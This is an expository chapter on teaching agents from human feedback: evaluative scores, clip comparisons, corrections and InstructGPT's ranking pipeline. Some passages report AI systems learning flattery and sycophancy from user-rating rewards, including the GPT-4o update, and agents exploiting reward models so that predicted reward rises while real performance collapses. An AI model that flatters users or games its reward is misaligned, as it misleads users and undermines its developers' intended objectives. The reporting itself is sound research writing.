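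Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) tested TAMER with a much larger group in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 (209 adults and 352 children) trained an agent to play a version of Super Mario. The agent learned to play from both adults' and children's scores. Visitors who could see how their agent ranked against those of their family or friends gave more scores. Their agents also seemed to do slightly better, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

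### Teachers who lost to their students

The strongest evidence that a teacher doesn't need to be good at the task comes from the Atari game Bowling. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced TAMER's weighted sum with a neural network so the agent could learn from screen images. Nine people each played two games, practiced scoring for 10 minutes and then trained a new agent for 15 minutes.

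A session produced roughly 1,000 scores, which is very little data for a network that takes in 51,200 pixel values. Warnell and colleagues used images from random play to train the first part of the network in advance to compress each image to 100 numbers, so the scores were needed only to train the small remaining part. The program also stored every score and reused it many times.

Six of the nine agents beat their trainers' average scores, and the other three matched them. On average, the agents overtook their trainers after 7 minutes and an expert player after 15. Standard deep reinforcement learning programs reached only 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Another nine people trained agents with the original TAMER on the same images, and those agents learned nothing useful.

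Two games are a rough measure of a person's ability, and the trainers may have improved with more practice. But the result makes sense, because anyone can see how many pins fall, even someone who can't time the spin of the ball. The agents could also combine the best moves from many throws, whereas behavior cloning would have copied the trainer's mistakes.

The timing of the scores also mattered. Trainers tended to wait for the pins to fall, two to four seconds after the important actions. Crediting all actions taken 0.2 to 4 seconds before a score worked better than a distribution that favored shorter delays. At about 20 actions per second, this spread each score over about 76 actions, most of which had little to do with the result.

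Even so, judging takes some skill. The computer science students and researchers who trained the Mountain Car agents first had to drive the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) found large differences even among people who only had to judge. Fifty untrained adults guided agents for 10 minutes in three games by moving a mouse up and down a scale. The agents also received the game's own rewards. In the harder games, the guided agents succeeded up to 30% more often than unguided ones.

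The participants had also taken tests of skills such as reaction time and mentally rotating shapes. The 15 with the best results trained better agents than the group as a whole. The strength of this relationship is unclear, because the paper gives an impossible correlation of 7.522 (the maximum is 1). But the results suggest that a good teacher, even one who can't play well, has to follow what the agent is doing and respond in time.

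### The same move, praised and then punished

TAMER assumes that a person always gives the same score to the same action in the same state. Knox and Stone already suspected that people expect more as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking through certain squares. Participants scored each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

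The dog's behavior was actually fixed in advance, and on the third attempt it always took a safe but roundabout route. People who had previously seen the dog walk straight through the forbidden squares gave the first step of that route an average score of 9.8. The average was −18.3 among those who had seen it take the roundabout route before, and −10.8 among those who had seen it take the best route. People therefore praised or punished the same step depending on how well they thought the dog could already do.

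MacGlashan and colleagues' answer was COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats each score as an estimate of the *advantage*, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current behavior:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected total if it follows that policy from state s onward. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 0, 5 and 10. If the agent almost always takes the worst action, V is about 0 and the middle action's advantage, Q − V, is about 5. Once the agent almost always takes the best action, V is about 10 and the middle action's advantage is about −5. A teacher can therefore praise the middle action at first and punish it later without being inconsistent.

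COACH uses the score f to change the policy directly. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes action a more likely in state s, the update is

θ ← θ + α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Praise makes the action more likely, punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. COACH divides each update by the action's current probability, π(s, a), so that common actions don't have more influence just because people score them more often. It also accounts for the teacher's reaction time and can spread a score over earlier actions when the teacher wants to reward a longer sequence.

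This avoids a problem with TAMER, where praise can make a robot stop doing what it was just praised for. Suppose TAMER predicts a score of 3 if a robot stays still and 2 if it moves forward. The robot stays still and the teacher gives it a score of 1. TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still toward 1, and if the prediction falls below 2, the robot starts moving. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot. With COACH, any positive score makes the action more likely.

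One of the researchers used COACH to train the robot in five behaviors, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned three of them but failed at the two that combined simpler behaviors. The trainer knew how COACH worked, so an untrained person might not do as well.

The advantage also doesn't fully explain the dog experiment. If the dog always takes the roundabout route, the first step of that route has an advantage of about 0, but people gave it −18.3. They may have been judging the step against the best route as well as against the dog's earlier behavior. The guarantee that COACH will reach a locally best policy depends on scores matching the advantage on average. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) found that COACH can perform poorly under three plausible ways of scoring, including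 scores based on the advantage, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

### Evaluative feedback in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still looking for ways to handle inconsistent scores. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) reused the scores from the 50 GUIDE participants and found that people often scored nearly identical behavior very differently at different times. They converted scores given within the same five seconds into comparisons. Agents trained on these comparisons did better than agents trained on the original scores in all three games when the data came from the 15 people with the best test results, but slightly worse in one game when it came from all 50. Combining the judgments of all 50 people solved this problem, but each agent then depended on many people's work.

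Another approach is to ask several people about the same action. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on an algorithm called Advise, in which people mark single actions as right or wrong. Suppose each answer is correct with probability C, and "right" answers outnumber "wrong" ones by Δ. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, the probability that it is right is

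C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

With C = 0.8, a lead of one answer gives a probability of 80%, and a lead of three gives 98%. The calculation assumes that people make mistakes independently, so it doesn't hold if they all misunderstand the task in the same way.

People also score the steps of language models' written reasoning, and chatbot users score whole replies with a thumbs-up or another reaction. Developers can collect these reactions at almost no cost, but few users give them. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, report that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on only about 0.1% of its messages. They trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward for new versions of the chatbot. In a live test, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them. However, it scored lower on helpfulness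 and safety, and too much weight on hearts could lead a chatbot to repeat endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update on April 25, 2025 made the model noticeably more eager to please, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward. In a statement quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI said its changes had weakened the influence of the main reward.

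Such ratings can mislead partly because of when users give them. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied Meta's character-playing chatbots in *CharacterFlywheel*. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a useful clarifying question but did give one to the final answer, so a model that predicted their ratings favored long answers over questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the chatbot was thanking them or saying good night, which taught the model to favor flattery. This is the same credit problem as in Mountain Car, but with delays of whole messages. Nie and colleagues no longer use these predictions as a direct reward. They use them only to help choose among several sampled replies for training, and the main reward comes from trained annotators' comparisons.

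## Choosing between two clips: the simulated backflip

A person who couldn't steer a one-legged robot through a backflip can still see which of two attempts comes closer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) from OpenAI and DeepMind used this ability to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. They needed 900 choices between pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour.

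The backflip fits poorly in the middle of the usual spectrum between per-step labels and one-off demonstrations. Comparing clips takes less skill than labeling or demonstrating, but the teacher has to keep returning to compare more clips while the agent learns, and the agent needs a huge amount of practice.

### From clips to a policy

The robot, called Hopper, is a single leg with three joints. No one wrote a reward function for the backflip. Instead, three processes ran at the same time:

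1. The agent practices, and a standard reinforcement learning program adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system cuts short clips from these attempts and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls it a tie or answers "can't tell."
3. A neural network, the reward model, trains on the choices so far and predicts a reward for each step.

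Each new batch of choices changes the reward model, which changes what the agent practices and so what the next clips show. A tie counts as half a choice for each clip, and the system discards "can't tell" answers. Clips last 1 to 2 seconds, and those of the simulated robots last 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task.

TAMER also learns to predict a person's judgments, but its agent only picks the action with the highest immediate predicted score. The backflip agent adds up predicted rewards over time, so it can learn to crouch because crouching makes a flip possible.

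### The Bradley-Terry formula

A choice shows only which clip the person preferred, but the agent needs a reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues connect the two with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let R_A be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in clip A, and R_B the same sum for clip B. The predicted chance that the person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

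Chess ratings work in a similar way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose the robot leans back and leaves the ground in clip A and falls forward in clip B. Each clip has four steps, to keep the example short.

| Clip | Predicted reward at each step | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.4, 0.9, 0.6 | 2.0 |
| B | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.0 |

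The predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.0) = 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Training minimizes the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. The loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31 if the person picks A and −ln 0.27 = 1.31 if they pick B, so the choice the model rated less likely changes it more.

The formula contains only the sums, so choosing A pushes up the rewards of all four steps in that clip equally. The choice doesn't show that the third step was the good one. The model has to learn that from many other clips with similar states.

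Adding the same number to every reward also leaves the prediction unchanged if the clips are equally long. The rewards therefore have no natural zero, and the program shifts and rescales them before the agent uses them.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues allow for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. If someone slips on a pair with sums of 12 and 2, this assumption reduces the loss from about 10 to about 3, so the mistake distorts the model less.

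### Choosing which pairs to show

A person's time is limited, so the system is meant to show the pairs that will improve the reward model the most. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the choices. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, then showed the ones for which the three models' predictions differed most.

For example, the models might give clip A a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of winning. The person's answer will show that at least one of them is badly wrong. If all three give it a 50% chance, the clips may be equally good, and the answer will probably change little.

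The evidence is mixed on whether picking pairs by disagreement saves effort. In some of the 2017 tasks, it worked worse than picking pairs at random. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) found that choosing uncertain pairs helped a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference in two simpler tasks.

Bıyık (2025), in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, reports a much larger benefit from picking the question whose answer should reveal the most about the reward function. His group's method needed about a tenth as much data as earlier selection methods. But Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, argue that such methods often assume a very simple reward function and in practice do little better than choosing questions at random. Selection is therefore an unreliable way to save human time when the reward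 model is a large neural network.

### An hour of judging and weeks of practice

Contractors who didn't know how the method worked supplied most of the feedback on standard tasks. They read one or two sentences about each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. The researchers judged the clips for the new behaviors, such as the backflip.

| Task | Comparisons | Human time |
|---|---|---|
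| Hopper doing backflips | 900 | under an hour |
| Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, moving on one leg | 800 | under an hour |
| Standard simulated robot tasks | 700 each | 35–58 minutes at 3–5 seconds per comparison |
| Atari games | 5,500 each | about 5 hours |

On the standard robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also tested a simulated judge, a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. Human comparisons ranged from half as useful as the program's to equally useful, except in Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, where they were more useful. The instructions for Ant told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this hint helped. Each result with human feedback comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

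Atari games were harder. In Qbert, where a character hops around a pyramid and changes the color of its blocks, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of this game are confusing to judge. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning even with the simulated judge's choices. In the racing game Enduro, the agent learned better from people's feedback than from the game's own score. An agent that moves at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but people rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

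The comparisons covered less than 1% of the agent's experience. In the Atari games, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contained 275,000 steps, while the agent practiced for 50 million. At 15 steps per second, those 50 million steps are about 39 days of play. Running many copies of the game at once reduced this to about a day.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that this computing cost about $25, compared with about $36 for five hours of human work at the US minimum wage. They concluded that reducing human feedback further would soon bring little benefit, because computing already cost nearly as much. This holds for games and simulations, but a physical robot would need 39 days to collect the same experience, as well as people to reset the scene and repair the robot.

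### Why comparisons continue during training

Christiano and colleagues also used the simulated judge to test what happens if all the comparisons come at the start of training. The agents performed poorly and sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so they repeated the same rally endlessly.

The cause resembles covariate shift in behavior cloning. The early clips used to train the reward model show only a clumsy agent. As the agent improves, it reaches states that appear in none of those clips, where the model's predictions may be wrong. The agent is also trained to maximize predicted reward, so it tends to find behavior that the model overrates. New comparisons correct the model in the states the agent now visits, much as DAgger collects labels in the states its learner visits.

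The system needs comparisons less often as training goes on. For the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons used clips from an untrained agent at the beginning. The rate of comparisons then fell, roughly halving by the time the agent had practiced twice as long.

Even this schedule requires the person to be available while the agent trains. The contractors signed up for time slots and sometimes had to wait because the server had no new clips. One contractor did not keep to the schedule, and the Hopper agent's progress became irregular.

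In a more recent study, *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), participants judged clips in seven three-minute rounds and waited about two minutes after each round while the program retrained. A session took about 35 minutes, including 21 minutes of giving feedback.

### How long a clip should be

Longer clips give the reward model more information per comparison, but less per frame. Christiano and colleagues found that people need a moment to understand even a very short clip, so shortening it further saves almost no time. For longer clips, judging time grows roughly in proportion to length. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which this was true.

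Replacing clips with single frames made performance much worse for the same number of comparisons. A single frame of a robot in midair doesn't show whether it is flipping or falling. Lee and colleagues also found that comparing longer segments of behavior worked better than comparing single steps.

In another test, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on each clip's true total reward instead of on choices. In the robot tasks, choices worked much better, even though an exact total contains more information. The totals varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. In Atari, where the program reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither approach was consistently better. The researchers also found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, which fits the problem of people's standards changing as they give evaluative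 feedback.

### Do comparisons sit in the middle?

The cases so far allow a rough comparison of clip preferences with per-step labels and one-off demonstrations. The tasks differ too much to rank the methods by minutes of human time, but the other rows of the table reflect how the methods work.

| | Per-step labels | Comparisons | One-off demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must be able to do | Name the right action | Recognize better behavior | Perform the task |
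| When the person must be available | In every round | At intervals throughout training | Before training |
| Practice by the agent | 20 laps in the kart game | 50 million steps in an Atari game | None for Pomerleau's van |
| Human time in these cases | 50 minutes until the kart stopped falling | Under an hour for the backflip, 5 hours for Atari | About 4 minutes |

Comparisons rank in the middle of the kinds of human input only on when the person must be available. The person can leave between batches, unlike a teacher labeling a live run, but must keep coming back until the agent has learned the task. Comparisons rank low on the skill they require from the person and extremely high on the practice they require from the agent.

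Whether comparisons need fewer human minutes than per-step labels depends on how fast a person can label. In the kart game, a label took a fifth of a second, and 50 minutes of labeling was no worse than an hour of comparing. A backflip action would take longer to label because it is a set of forces on the robot's joints. At three seconds per label, someone could label 1,200 steps in an hour. At the 10 to 40 steps per second used in the robot tasks, that covers between 30 seconds and two minutes of movement. In less than an hour of comparing, the teachers judged 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips, or 45 minutes of movement.

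Choosing between clips still takes some knowledge of the task. Contractors had instructions to play each Atari game for five minutes first, because it's often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. For the robots, someone who understood the task had to write rules for which joint counted as the center and which result mattered more if two clips were close.

Comparisons are most useful when the person can't demonstrate the behavior. Bıyık describes how researchers used comparisons to help adjust an exoskeleton, a powered frame worn on the legs, for its users' comfort. A user can feel which of two walking patterns is better without knowing how to control the motors.

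But Bıyık also warns that each answer, though easy to give, contains little information, so a robot may need many more interactions than it would with demonstrations. He argues that so many rounds are impractical for ordinary users. His group found that a robot learned the reward function almost twice as fast from verbal comments on a single attempt, such as a request for larger slices of cake, as from comparisons, partly because people had less to watch.

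### Reducing the number of comparisons

PEBBLE, a method by Lee and colleagues, reduces the number of comparisons needed in two ways. The first is to let the agent explore alone before the person sees any clips. An untrained agent mostly twitches, which gives the person little to judge. PEBBLE rewards the agent for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so the first clips the person sees show a variety of movements.

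Whenever the reward model changes, the method also recalculates the predicted reward for every step the agent has taken and trains on those steps again. The 2017 method's reinforcement learning programs learned mainly from new attempts, so each improvement took more practice.

With PEBBLE, researchers taught Hopper a backflip using 50 comparisons and taught a four-legged robot to wave a leg using 200. The 2017 backflip took 18 times as many comparisons as PEBBLE's. However, neither study scored the quality of the flips, and the teachers in both were researchers who knew how the method worked.

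Lee and colleagues also show why people might want to compare clips even when a reward function exists. A simulated walker trained on a standard reward function got the maximum score by walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons, it walked on both legs.

Robot arms needed far more comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh note that PEBBLE used 25,000 comparisons, all from a simulated judge, to learn to open a drawer. Their own method starts with a reward model trained on ten earlier tasks, since opening a window has something in common with opening a door. The program looks for starting values that fit a new task after a few training steps. After each batch of new comparisons, it returns to these values and refits the model to all the comparisons for the new task.

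On six new tasks, this method succeeded almost every time on nearly all of them, with a twentieth of the comparisons PEBBLE had used. With that few comparisons, PEBBLE learned nothing useful. The table shows how long the comparisons would take a person at three to five seconds each.

| Method and task | Comparisons | Judging time |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | 900 | 45–75 minutes |
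| PEBBLE, backflip | 50 | 3–4 minutes |
| PEBBLE, opening a drawer | 25,000 | 21–35 hours |
| A twentieth of the drawer comparisons | 1,250 | 1–2 hours |

The last row leaves out the data from the ten earlier tasks. In these tests, a program with access to the true rewards supplied that data without human input. If people had to provide it, the method would save time only for someone who planned to teach many related tasks.

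Kompatscher and colleagues instead tried to collect more comparisons per minute. Their interface sorts the agent's clips into groups of similar behavior and lets the person prefer one whole group to another. If the groups contain three and five clips, the program records five pairs. In one demonstration, the researchers produced a double backflip from 1,032 pairs in 34 minutes.

Ten people with reinforcement learning experience also taught Hopper to move forward, using both the group interface and single pairs. In the same 21 minutes, they produced 86.7% more preferences with groups, and 10.8% of these were wrong, compared with 12.8% for single pairs. Agents trained with groups also scored higher on average, but with ten participants this difference could be due to chance. Participants found the group interface harder to use and more mentally demanding, so part of the time saved came from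 extra effort.

### Treating a correction as a comparison

When a person takes over from a robot, they show a better action and reject the one the robot was about to take. A program can record this as a comparison without asking the person another question. The person needs the skill to correct the robot, but each correction provides more training data.

Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, apply the Bradley-Terry formula to three kinds of input. They assume that a corrected movement is better than the robot's original one, and that a demonstration or correction is better than slightly distorted, computer-generated copies of it. Ordinary comparisons enter the formula unchanged, and the reward model trains on all the pairs together.

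Their program has a model of how the robot arm moves, so it can calculate a path with a high predicted reward instead of having the arm practice by trial and error. This removes the most demanding part of the backflip method, but the calculation would be much harder for a task such as folding a shirt, where the program would also have to predict how the cloth moves.

Fifteen people taught the arm one of three tasks, such as carrying a cup close to a table. They gave six inputs: two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons. Teaching and training took about 10 minutes, compared with more than 15 for two reinforcement learning methods that also received six inputs. The arm performed better than with those methods on all three tasks. Interactive behavior cloning also took about 10 minutes, so the time saving came from skipping practice, not from the comparisons. Participants didn't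 find the combined method clearly easier to use.

### Several comparisons from one takeover

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) get several comparisons from each takeover. Their driving interface shows where the simulated car will go over the next second if it continues its current action. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over. The program then records a comparison for each of the next few predicted states, on the assumption that the person's action would be better than the car's there too.

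The program trains the policy on these pairs directly, without a reward model. If a⁺ is the person's action and a⁻ the car's, the predicted chance that the person prefers a⁺ in state s is

P = π(s, a⁺)^β / (π(s, a⁺)^β + π(s, a⁻)^β)

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the policy gives action a, and β controls how strongly differences count. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the summed reward replaced by β times the logarithm of π(s, a). Training raises P by making the person's action more likely and the car's less likely. The program also imitates the person's actions during takeovers.

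In a test with human teachers, the teacher controlled the car for 2,900 of 10,000 steps, and the trained policy completed 76% of new drives. The six other interactive methods needed between 3,200 and 6,900 human-controlled steps and succeeded at most 46% of the time. The session took 12 minutes, but the teacher had to watch throughout, so the method reduced human control more than it reduced the attention required.

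The method still depended heavily on imitation. In tests with a program as the teacher, the success rate was 81% with both imitation and comparisons, 42% with imitation alone and only 4% with comparisons alone. Applying each correction to four predicted states gave the best results. With more states, performance eventually fell, because a turn that avoids a crash now may be wrong half a second later.

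### Previewing a real robot's movements

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) brought this idea to a physical robot arm in November 2026. The operator wears a headset that shows the arm's planned path in the room, and takes over when the path looks wrong. During the takeover, the policy still produces a new plan every half second, but the arm doesn't carry it out. The program pairs each rejected plan with what the arm did instead over the next 1.5 seconds.

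Both halves of each pair start from the same real state, so the method doesn't have to guess what the person would do in a predicted state. A three-second takeover can produce about five comparisons. The operator hands back control when the latest plan looks right, so the program doesn't count that plan as rejected.

With five correction episodes per condition, this method had an average success rate of 70.3% for one type of policy, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. For a large pretrained policy, the rates were 76.9% and 57.8%. The tasks included folding a towel and putting a carrot in a pot. Jiang and colleagues matched the number of episodes but didn't report how many minutes people spent watching and correcting.

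HG-DAgger's operators had no preview, so the main result combines two changes. Further tests separated their effects, using only three or ten initial demonstrations per task. The table gives the average success rate over the four tasks, with 100 attempts per cell.

| When the operator corrected the robot | Imitating the corrections | Treating them as comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Without a preview | 37% | 31% |
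| With a preview | 40% | 54% |
| Two episodes with a preview, three without | 52% | 12% |

With previewed corrections, comparisons beat imitation by 14 percentage points using the same human input. Without a preview, they did slightly worse. With a mixture of the two, comparisons failed badly, while imitation did almost as well as the best result from comparisons. Comparisons can therefore learn more from each correction, but only when every correction is previewed. An operator who sometimes catches an error late, as most people would, might be better off with imitation.

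### Learning from the moment of takeover

The timing of a correction may also contain information. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) assumes that a robot's behavior gets steadily worse in the person's eyes until they step in, so each state before the takeover counts as better than the state that follows it. If someone takes over after five seconds and the program records ten states per second, one correction produces about 50 such comparisons. The corrected path also counts as better than the path the robot had planned.

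Wang tested this on 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it moved objects. Comparisons from before the takeover best predicted when a person would step in, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds. Comparisons between the corrected and planned paths were good for inferring where the person wanted the object to go. A combination did well at both, including for people whose corrections were not used in training.

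But all 50 comparisons depend on one decision to step in and on the assumption of a steady decline, so they aren't separate judgments. That assumption would be wrong if the robot worked well for four seconds and then slipped. Wang didn't train a robot with the learned values, so the study doesn't measure any saving in human effort.

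## Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards: instruction-following language models

Comparing an agent's attempts teaches it little while they are still clumsy. Demonstrations can get it past this stage, and comparisons can then improve it further. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model that follows written instructions, in this order. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked answers the model had written. Since then, researchers have come to use language models instead of people for much of the judging in published work, at a cent or two per comparison.

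### A game tester and nine Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested the combination of demonstrations and comparisons on nine games. An expert game tester recorded three to nine attempts at each game, or 12 to 84 minutes of play, and the agent first learned to imitate these recordings. It then practiced for 50 million steps while a reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips, as in the backflip study. Making 6,800 comparisons would take about nine hours at the paper's assumed rate of 750 per hour.

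In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require a lot of exploration, agents that learned only from comparisons made no progress. In Qbert, demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons worked better than 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

The comparisons were just as useful to agents that had learned by imitation. With about 1,000 comparisons, these agents beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. In the racing game Enduro, the tester drove poorly and the trained agents did better in every condition, so the demonstrations held the agents back.

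Demonstrations can also produce comparisons without extra human work. If the program assumes that the tester's clips are better than the untrained agent's, 500 human comparisons at the start yield another 1,000. This helped in the games that required exploration but hurt in Breakout, where the tester had missed the best strategy.

A program that knew the true score made most of the comparisons in these experiments. Human contractors did about as well in most games but clearly worse in three. Dying doesn't lower the score in Montezuma's Revenge, but the contractors marked down clips in which the character died, and the agent became passive.

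Ibarz and colleagues also trained new agents on finished reward models from successful runs, without further comparisons. In three games, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, so even a reward model that had worked well for one agent needed new comparisons to train another.

### One demonstration and ten questions

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, studied the same order of teaching with robots. They assume that the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum, ω · Φ. Φ lists known features, such as a car's speed and its distance from other cars, and ω says how much the person cares about each. The robot only has to learn ω. A demonstration D changes its belief b about ω as follows:

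b(ω) ∝ P(ω) exp(β ω · Φ(D))

P(ω) is the belief before the demonstration, and β is the assumed reliability of the demonstrator. Weights that give the demonstration a high reward become more likely. The program then asks the person to compare pairs of trajectories and updates the belief after each answer, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that demonstrations should come first because they help the program choose better questions. Let I be the amount of information gained about ω. After seeing D, the program can pick the question q* whose answer should reveal the most. Let q be the question it would have picked without seeing D. Then

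I(D) + I(q* given D) ≥ I(D) + I(q given D)

The left side is the total when the demonstration comes first, and the right side is the total when the question does, since the same two pieces of information add up to the same amount in either order. Asking first can therefore at best tie. With several questions the argument is less rigorous, because the program picks them one at a time and the best first question doesn't always begin the best series.

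In simulations, one demonstration and 10 questions worked as well as 30 questions alone for driving, 35 for landing a spacecraft and 20 for reaching with a robot arm. For the arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one because it was hard to control, and flaws in the demonstrations shifted the learner's estimate of the weights away from their true values.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 questions. They thought the robot did the task better with the second method, and more of them wanted to use it again, but they didn't find it easier. The program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, so the 15 questions added about 11 minutes of waiting.

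### Forty contractors and three stages

For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. A written answer is therefore a demonstration. Training a model to reproduce such answers, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning, is behavior cloning.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, began with GPT-3, a model that had learned to continue internet text. They trained it in three stages:

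1. GPT-3 learned to imitate answers that contractors had written to 12,725 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, and a reward model learned to predict their preferences.
3. The model answered 31,144 prompts from customers, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to get higher predicted rewards. This stage used no new human judgments.

The first figure overstates how much the contractors wrote. At the start of the project, they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple training items from it by selecting different examples. The answers were also short. Half of the answers to contractor-written prompts had 18 tokens or fewer.

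Most of the ranked answers came from models that had learned only from demonstrations, so the contractors didn't have to follow the agent's progress as closely as the people who taught the backflip did. The third stage penalized the language model for moving too far from the demonstration-trained model, to keep it from exploiting errors in the reward model.

### From a ranking to comparisons

A person who ranks K answers has implicitly compared every pair. Each of the K answers pairs with K − 1 others, but this counts every pair twice, so the ranking gives K(K − 1)/2 comparisons. Ranking four answers, A to D, gives six comparisons: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD.

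These comparisons aren't independent, because if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. A ranking of K items without ties is one of K! possible orders, so it contains at most log₂(K!) bits, while the same number of independent comparisons could contain one bit each.

| Answers ranked | Comparisons | Most information in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits |
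| 6 | 15 | 9.5 bits |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits |

InstructGPT's reward model learned from 33,207 rankings. Each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, for a total of about 200,000 to 1.2 million. Counting comparisons instead of rankings would therefore exaggerate the human work by a factor of 6 to 36.

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the overlap also caused the reward model to overfit after a single pass through the data, because each answer appeared in K − 1 separate updates. They fixed this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once and averaging their losses. This was also faster, because the reward model had to score each answer only once.

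### What each stage added

Contractors preferred the demonstration-trained models to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had a prompt carefully chosen to help it follow instructions. Training on comparisons brought a further large gain. In tests on customer prompts, people preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of a same-sized model trained only on demonstrations about 73% of the time, and to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size.

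The study didn't hold human time equal, so we can't conclude from the 73% that an hour of ranking helps more than an hour of writing. The source of the prompts also changed, from 89% contractor-written in the first stage to 80% customer-written in the second and entirely customer-written in the third. The test used customer prompts, so some of the gain may have come from practice on similar requests.

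The comparisons also required more computing than the demonstrations. Training the largest model on demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, and the reinforcement learning took 60, while GPT-3's original training had used 3,640. The agent's practice took relatively little computing because GPT-3 could already write before it was trained to follow instructions.

### The time it takes to write and to judge

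Someone writing an answer has to find the content and put it into words, while someone comparing two answers has to read both and may have to check facts. OpenAI researchers measured the difference in two earlier projects. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people wrote or compared summaries of book passages. In *WebGPT* (2021), people answered questions by searching the web or compared such answers.

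| Task | Writing one answer | Comparing two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing a book passage | 6.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Answering a question from web sources | 15 minutes | 10 minutes |

Comparing two summaries was only about a third faster than writing one. People spent 2.5 minutes reading the book passage for either task. When they made three comparisons after one reading, the estimated time per comparison fell to 2.3 minutes. The web comparisons took at least 120 times as long as the clip comparisons in the backflip study.

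Judging text can also take considerable education. WebGPT used mostly graduates both to write answers and to compare them. OpenAI chose InstructGPT's contractors partly for their writing, looking for an average score of about 6 out of 7 on sample answers, and partly for rankings that matched the researchers' own about 75% of the time. It therefore didn't hire people who could judge text but not write it, even though comparisons require less skill. Even these contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

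### How to divide a budget

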